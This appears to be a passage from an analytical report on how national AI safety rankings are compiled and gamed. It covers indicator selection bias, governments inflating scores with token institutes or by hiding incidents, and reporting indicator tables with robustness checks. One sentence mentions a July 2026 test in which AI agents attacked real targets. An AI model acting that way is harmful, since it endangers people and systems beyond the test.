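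Two further tests would give better evidence of bias. The first would pool the indicators from all these indexes, draw thousands of random selections and weights, and record where each country usually ranks. If compilers' own countries kept landing near the top of their possible range in their own indexes, and rivals near the bottom, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The second would have coders from a third country make the yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a cybercrime law counts as an AI safety law, without knowing which country each document comes from. Nobody seems to have run either test. So far, the evidence suggests that compilers rarely put their own country first, but their choice of what to measure tends to suit it.

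### What happens when governments aim at the ranking

A ranking can help by embarrassing governments into action. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that such indexes can build trust by tracking how governance develops. The Fudan centre notes that second-tier scores are so close that small changes in one dimension can change a country's rank, and sees this as an incentive for governments to improve.

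Close scores also make easy improvements attractive. In the AGILE Index, a country earns full marks on four indicators, worth 3.6 points in total, by publishing one national AI strategy with an implementation plan, a passage on training and a section on ethics. Raising the safety-paper indicator from 50 to 100 would take years and a lot of money but add only 0.8 points.

All 40 countries have now published a strategy. South Africa had none in the previous edition, although there is no evidence that the index prompted it to publish one. Every country therefore scores 100 on this indicator, so it no longer distinguishes between them. It also doesn't measure whether countries have carried out their strategies.

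Having a national AI safety institute offers the largest gain. Under the same assumptions as in the Argentine case, Germany would have added 16.7 points to its *Global Index for AI Safety* score by naming an office as its institute, even if the office had no engineers. Germany would have moved from ninth to sixth place, past Singapore.

An index that subtracts points for reported incidents gives countries a reason to hide them. Britain would lose points because its AI Security Institute disclosed the July 2026 accident in which AI agents attacked real targets during a test, while a country that hid a similar accident would lose none. Indexes that fill gaps from a country's other scores also reward withholding data, as with country A's missing figure.

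Governments also choose which numbers to publicise. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD's 2026 ranking* repeats a list from the state news agency. The list includes second place for companies' awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks and fourth for carrying out the national AI strategy, but no overall rank. IMD takes 37 of its 88 criteria from a survey of executives, and several of the Saudi results appear to come from that survey. With 88 criteria and 70 countries, most governments can find a criterion on which they rank well. The kingdom's eleventh place in the *Global Index for AI Safety* was publicised in a similar way, along with the misread figure for its share of research.

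People who compile a ranking can make it harder to game by favoring indicators that are hard to fake, such as technical staff, chip-hours used on tests, and evaluations with published methods. They can also credit countries for disclosing accidents. Neither step removes the incentive to game the ranking, and both need data that few governments publish.

### Reporting a table in place of a rank

A table of separate indicators avoids most of these problems, because it needs no weights and leaves gaps visible. Each row should give a range wherever reasonable definitions or counting rules produce different figures. It should also give the source and the years the data cover, which may be well before the publication date. The example below uses figures from earlier sections.

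| Indicator | United States | China | United Kingdom | Source and period | Order that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles in English | 11,829 | 6,772 | 2,471 | ETO, 2019–2024 | United States, China, United Kingdom |
| Share of safety or responsible AI papers, across several counts | 21–30% | 12–53% | 4–7% | ETO, *Global Index for AI Safety*, Stanford HAI; periods from 2018 to 2025 | United Kingdom behind both; no order between the other two |
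| Technical staff at the main state testing body | Perhaps 30–40 | Unknown | More than 100 | Transformer, UK AISI; 2026 | United Kingdom ahead of United States; China unranked |
| Average company safety grade, out of 4.3 | 1.73–1.78 | 0.74 | 2.01 or none | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | United States ahead of China; United Kingdom depends on one company |
| Company spending on safety | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – | None |

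The last column takes the most work to fill in. For a single indicator, the analyst checks whether the order of countries stays the same under every reasonable definition, counting rule and assumption about missing data.

If a client insists on one overall ranking, the analyst should test it by recalculating the scores many times, varying the weights, the type of average, the rescaling method and the treatment of missing data, and leaving out one indicator at a time. An order that holds in, say, 95% of the runs is worth reporting. The threshold is arbitrary, so the analyst should choose it before seeing the results.

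Countries A and B fail this test. If all possible weights are treated as equally likely, A leads on the ordinary average 61% of the time. Requiring each indicator to carry at least a fifth of the weight raises that only to 70%. B leads 57.5 to 45 when the research indicator is left out, and 57.5 to 55 when talent is left out. A stays ahead only when evaluation, its weak point, is left out.

A third country, C, scores 40 for research, 15 for evaluation and 50 for talent. It is below both A and B on every indicator, so it comes third under any weights and either kind of average. The analyst can report that A and B each rank first or second, that C ranks third, and that A does more research while B is better able to test models.
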